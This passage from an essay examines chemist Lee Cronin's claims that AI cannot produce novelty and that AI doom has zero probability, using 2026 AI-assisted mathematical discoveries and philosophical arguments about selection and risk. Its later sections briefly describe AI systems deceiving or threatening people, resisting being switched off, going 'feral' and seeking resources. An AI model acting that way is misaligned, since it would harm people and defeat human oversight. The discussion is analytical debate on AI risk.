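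Tao also explained why the example works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial in the pair, so the map sends three different pairs to the same point. If the two polynomials share no root, a small change to the pair can't make the factors swap roles, so the map can still be undone locally. The hard part is fitting this into ordinary three-dimensional space. A well-chosen slice does it, and Tao could confirm this by calculation but had no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

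Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map, according to *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), a computer check of the result. People did much, but not all, of the explaining afterwards. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) traces one geometric explanation to a comment that Andy Jiang posted a day later, and Jiang had also used AI to find that explanation.

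The counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture can't have been in the training set, because nobody had one. Cronin's defenders might still say that it was implicit there. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows how someone could have reached one without AI, using only very elementary mathematics. But van den Essen had worked on the problem since 1985 and hadn't found that route before. Cronin's account also gives us reason to expect a route in hindsight. He told Fridman that collisions of known things produce unknown things, which then become part of the dataset and "don't appear weird".

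In assembly theory, as Cronin and Walker describe it, each new possibility leads to a succession of others, and mathematicians soon built on the counterexample. Gao reports that Gallagher had an infinite family of counterexamples a day later, and Gao's own paper constructs examples in every dimension above two. Gao says that the main idea was his and that Claude Fable 5 helped with the proofs and the writing.

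So the Jacobian result passes the fairer version of Cronin's test, but van den Essen found it "not at all clear" how Alpöge had arrived at the example. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the model followed an idea or tried a great many candidates, and Cronin had asked Fridman how one could distinguish trial and error from new knowledge.

### A result with a shorter trail

The record is clearer for a related result. The Gaussian Moments Conjecture concerns averages of polynomials in random variables, and mathematicians already knew that if it were true, the Jacobian conjecture would be true as well. Disproving the Jacobian conjecture therefore meant that the Gaussian Moments Conjecture also had a counterexample. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) describes how its human author told ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro the news and asked whether a small counterexample might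 exist. The model produced one in four variables with no further human input. Claude Fable 5, when shown this example, found one in three variables.

Here an expert with the audit trail could have predicted that a counterexample existed, but not what a small one would look like. The most useful hint was in the prompt, so this result is a weaker test of novelty than the Jacobian one. It is better evidence against Cronin's point about correction, because nobody steered the model between the question and the answer.

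In both cases a person chose the question, and the answer could be checked quickly and conclusively, as is possible in mathematics but in few other subjects. A model that can find a degree-seven polynomial map may still be poor at work where answers are harder to check. Cronin can fairly point to this dependence on human questions and easy checks, but he can no longer hold that everything a model produces is already in its training set.

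## Why does Cronin reject AGI and AI doom?

A machine that never had an original idea could still do great harm, so Cronin needs further arguments for his confidence that AI will not cause a catastrophe. He gave most of them on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023. He said "we don't have any intelligence yet" and that he calls AI "autonomous informatics" just to make people grumpy. He thought AGI was far away and put P(doom), the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at zero.

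Cronin doesn't think AGI is impossible, though. "It's a matter of when and what hardware," he told Fridman, and he doubted that today's computers were the right hardware. His laboratory was working on a chemical brain, which he calls "Chem Machina" after the film *Ex Machina*. He wanted to engineer a gel into a reprogrammable hybrid computer, which he thought could train models "billions of times cheaper" and combine knowledge from different fields. But he said he would never make an intelligence this way, because a gel has no neurons or glial cells (which support neurons). The gel is a plan for better hardware, and he has not proposed a design for AGI.

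He was less consistent on regulation. He called AI regulation nonsensical and asked why anyone would regulate Excel, but a few minutes later he said he was happy to accept regulation of the systems he makes. He also wished that people in AI would learn from the consensus against chemical and biological weapons. He seems to oppose regulation that rests on speculation about AGI and stops people from generating knowledge.

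Cronin does accept some risks. He wanted to "go on the record" as worried about fake users and fake data, and he warned that people could use AI to manipulate others. He objects to the idea that the machine itself will become the threat.

### Only evolution has made a general intelligence

Cronin told Fridman that "the only AGIs that exist in the universe are produced by evolution". He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, while ChatGPT needs a cluster of computers that draws thousands. He also compared AGI to the self-replicating nanobots that the engineer Eric Drexler imagined. Cronin thinks nobody can build them because we lack the precision and resources, and that the only working molecular machines came from evolution.

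This argument relies on assembly theory more than his others do. Cronin and Walker hold that objects above the assembly threshold arise only through "extant evolutionary or intelligent lineages". Engineers belong to an intelligent lineage, so the things they build can lie above the threshold. The theory gives a reason why a general intelligence won't form spontaneously, but it doesn't limit what people could build deliberately.

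Without the theory's support, the argument is an observation about what has happened so far. Powered flight was also limited to evolved animals until engineers built aircraft, which don't flap their wings. Brains are very efficient, running on 20 watts, but an inefficient machine can still do the work.

Cronin also objected to the idea of superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than people. He called it a category error to assume that anything we make will be more intelligent than we are. Chess computers beat everyone, he said, but that only shows they are very good at chess. Fridman replied with the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment in which an AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. He argued that such a system would need to be smart in only a few specific ways, and that people might hand it more control as it became more capable.

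"I think that that's right," Cronin answered, and he agreed that people have to think about unintended consequences. This is a bigger concession than he made it sound, because his doubts about AGI are much less reassuring if a system that is merely very capable can do serious damage.

### Where does a model's intention come from?

Cronin says computer scientists make another category error when they talk about AI making decisions. Reasoning requires intention, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast, and a model's intention comes from the person who prompted or programmed it. Fridman suggested that someone could start a model and let it keep talking by itself. Cronin replied that a person would still have started it, so the intention would come from outside.

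Assembly theory also traces objects back to whatever made them, but it has no measure of intention, and it gives no reason to stop at the person who typed the prompt rather than continue to that person's parents and evolutionary history. Cronin stops there because he thinks people have free will. He bases this on his conjecture that the future is open, so his argument depends on that conjecture. He also told Fridman that "we have no understanding of how humans make decisions", which makes it hard to be confident that machines can't make them.

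Agency came up again in his 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, who argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. According to the chapter list from Doom Debates, they compared the intent of a "RescueBot" with that of a clock. The comparison is useful because a clock turns its hands whatever happens around it, while a robot looking for survivors in a collapsed building has to try another door when the first one is blocked. Its maker chose the goal, but the robot works out how to reach it and may find a way that the maker would have forbidden. That could endanger people in its path whether or not the intention is truly the robot's own.

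The maker may not have chosen the AI's goal. Lawfare describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, compare AI training to evolution. Evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, yet it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. Similarly, training that rewards helpful behaviour might produce a system with strange goals that show up only in new surroundings. Soares told Mounk that when a model threatens someone, its makers can't find and fix a faulty line of code, as they could with ordinary software.

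Cronin has more reason than most people to take this analogy seriously, because he believes that selection produced human minds, including their imagination. If selection can produce wants that nobody designed, training might too, since it also keeps some possibilities and discards others. Knowing who built a model therefore doesn't tell us what goals it will pursue, though the analogy doesn't show how likely undesigned goals are or that they would be hostile.

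### Asteroids and anti-gravity

Cronin's third argument is that "we don't know the probability of AGI because we have no mechanism." Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike, he told Fridman, because asteroids have hit the Earth before and the mechanism is known. He compared AGI to anti-gravity. Someone might discover anti-gravity tomorrow and the atmosphere might float away, but nobody worries about it because nobody knows of any way it could happen.

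In the 2026 paper, Cronin and Walker give a more careful version of this idea, although they don't apply it to AI risk. They distinguish the possible from the probable and treat a thing's probability as a property of the environment that produces it. The probability that a ribosome forms, for example, is a property of the cell, not of the ribosome. If no mechanism for producing something exists yet, they decline to give a probability because there is nothing for it to describe.

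If AGI is in the same position, then P(doom) is undefined, which doesn't make it zero. Cronin also went from undefined to zero when he assigned a probability to the Boltzmann brain. The difference matters especially to someone who has to decide whether to take precautions, because being unable to estimate the probability of doom doesn't mean it won't happen.

The comparison between AGI and anti-gravity is also doubtful. By Cronin and Walker's standard, general intelligence is possible, as ribosomes are, because people already have it, whereas nobody has ever seen anything fall upwards. A probability of AGI could also belong to an actual environment, namely the laboratories, chips and training methods that keep producing more capable systems, so people have a concrete basis for disputing whether these will lead to AGI.

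Cronin's belief that AGI will arrive eventually makes his zero harder still to defend. Leaving aside catastrophes from lesser AI, the probability of doom is the product of two others:

P(doom) = P(AGI) × P(doom | AGI)

The last term is the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Cronin's own view implies that P(AGI) is close to 1 over a long enough period. The product can then be zero only if P(doom | AGI) is zero, which would mean that no AGI on any hardware could ever cause a catastrophe. Cronin also says that people who intend to do bad things can do them, and some of those people might have an AGI. He could reply that such a disaster would be the fault of the AGI's users and shouldn't count as "AGI doom", but just as many people would die.

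Many philosophers and statisticians hold the Bayesian view that a probability expresses how strongly someone expects an event, given their evidence. Such a probability needs no known mechanism and can apply to events that have never happened. Cronin and Walker say they depart from this view, and from those that define probability by frequencies or physical tendencies. Their definition may suit their physics, but other people can still hold and compare degrees of belief about AI.

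A Bayesian who chooses zero can never learn otherwise. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will cause a catastrophe, then sees evidence that is 100 times as likely if it will as if it won't. Her odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%. Someone who starts at zero stays at zero after the same evidence, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Cronin says "I never say never" elsewhere in the interview, so he probably doesn't mean that the probability is literally zero. He may just mean that the risk is too small to bother with, but that estimate needs evidence too.

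Cronin's complaint is much stronger against precise figures. He recalled that Yudkowsky's estimate was 95% and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's was 2%, though he warned that he had seen the second figure online and could be wrong. Astronomers can constrain their estimates of asteroid strikes by counting craters and tracking orbits. Nobody has comparable data for AGI, so estimates as far apart as 2% and 95% are to be expected.

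### Breeding machines

Fridman said that more intelligent species on Earth have come to dominate less intelligent ones, which he considered relevant evidence. People and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals, according to *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper by Boudry and Friederich in *Philosophical Studies*. But all of these animals evolved, and evolution favored the ones that competed successfully for food, territory and mates. A machine with a different origin might have no drive to dominate anything.

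Cronin didn't develop this thought, but Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, philosophers at Ghent and Groningen, argue for something close to it in reply to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. Hendrycks had argued in 2023 that natural selection would make advanced AI selfish. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems meet these conditions because companies build different models, some do better than others, and developers carry successful features over into the next ones.

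Boudry and Friederich reply that these are only minimum conditions, and that the result depends on who or what selects. In the wild, selection is blind and often favours aggression. Dog breeders look ahead and pick the animals they want, so many generations of fierce competition can produce a docile spaniel. AI developers, they argue, are more like breeders. As long as customers, safety tests and regulators reject dangerous models, there is no clear reason why a selfish model should win.

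Boudry and Friederich argue that commercial competition need not push AI developers to cut corners, since aviation and nuclear power became safer while companies and countries competed. An airline that neglects safety can lose its customers, as Pan Am did after the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, which exposed its security failures and contributed to its bankruptcy. They admit that AI is harder to make safe, because it has so many uses and its makers don't understand how it works inside. But they add that breeders managed for centuries without understanding genes, though new potato varieties sometimes turned out to be poisonous.

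Cronin agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that regulating AI now is like regulating jet engines before anyone has invented them. The comparison is awkward for him because Boudry and Friederich count regulation among the pressures that made flying safe and could keep AI tame. The careful version of the claim that machines will lack a drive to dominate therefore relies partly on regulation, which Cronin dismissed as premature.

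Boudry and Friederich say their argument would fail if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without human control, varying, and competing for computing time and money. Blind selection could then take over and favour the systems that are hardest to switch off, and they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI* (2026), draw a similar line between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but they think AI capable of Darwinian evolution may emerge soon. According to a release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, their remedy is "absolute and complete" human control over the reproduction of AI. Boudry replied in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that the feral scenario is further off than they suggest.

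A machine could also behave dangerously without having evolved. Whatever goal a system has, it will usually do better if it keeps running and has more resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell sums it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry and Friederich put this argument outside the scope of their paper, and in Quillette Boudry calls its assumptions about intelligence and motivation contested. He may well be right, but Cronin can't answer the argument by pointing out that machines haven't evolved, because it doesn't depend on their having evolved.

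Cronin can't use assembly theory to support this argument either. The breeding argument depends on the difference between blind selection and selection by someone with foresight, but Cronin and Walker define selection broadly enough to cover both. Wolves and spaniels are both products of selection in their sense, and the assembly index doesn't measure whether either animal will bite.

### Harm without intention or novelty

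None of the risks that Cronin accepts requires a machine that has intentions of its own or produces real novelty. A network of fake users can spread an old lie with old techniques. Cronin gave a more telling example on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that no virus has wiped out all life because one that kills too well destroys everything nearby and can't spread. Viruses have still killed enormous numbers of people without intending anything.

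Fridman pointed out that killing eight billion people is a much smaller task than killing all life. Cronin granted that a malicious person could engineer something bad, but said that "we would see it coming" and could do something about it. He also thought that the AI in the paperclip scenario would run out of energy and materials. That is a fair objection to the idea of covering the planet in paperclips, but a disaster on a human scale would need far less of both. His claim that we would see a disaster coming also assumes that someone is watching for it.

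An AI that could only repeat known attacks might be less dangerous, because defenders would at least know what to prepare for. But known attacks often work, and the mathematical results of 2026 make it unwise to assume that AI will never find a new one.

How much control people give to AI probably matters more. Fridman worried about giving it control of power grids and weapons. Cronin, half joking, said that he would "really like an AI to be in charge of all world politics", which is at odds with his claim that AI can't make decisions. Fridman feared a mistake that left perhaps 5% of the world suffering deeply, rather than extinction, and Cronin said that he understood.

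AI systems have already behaved in ways that their makers didn't plan. Boudry and Friederich mention emerging signs of "deceptive" and "manipulative" AI that the programmers had not explicitly intended. Knowing what the programmers intended therefore isn't enough to predict what a system will do. Such behaviour doesn't show that extinction is likely, though, since deceiving people is a long way from overpowering humanity.
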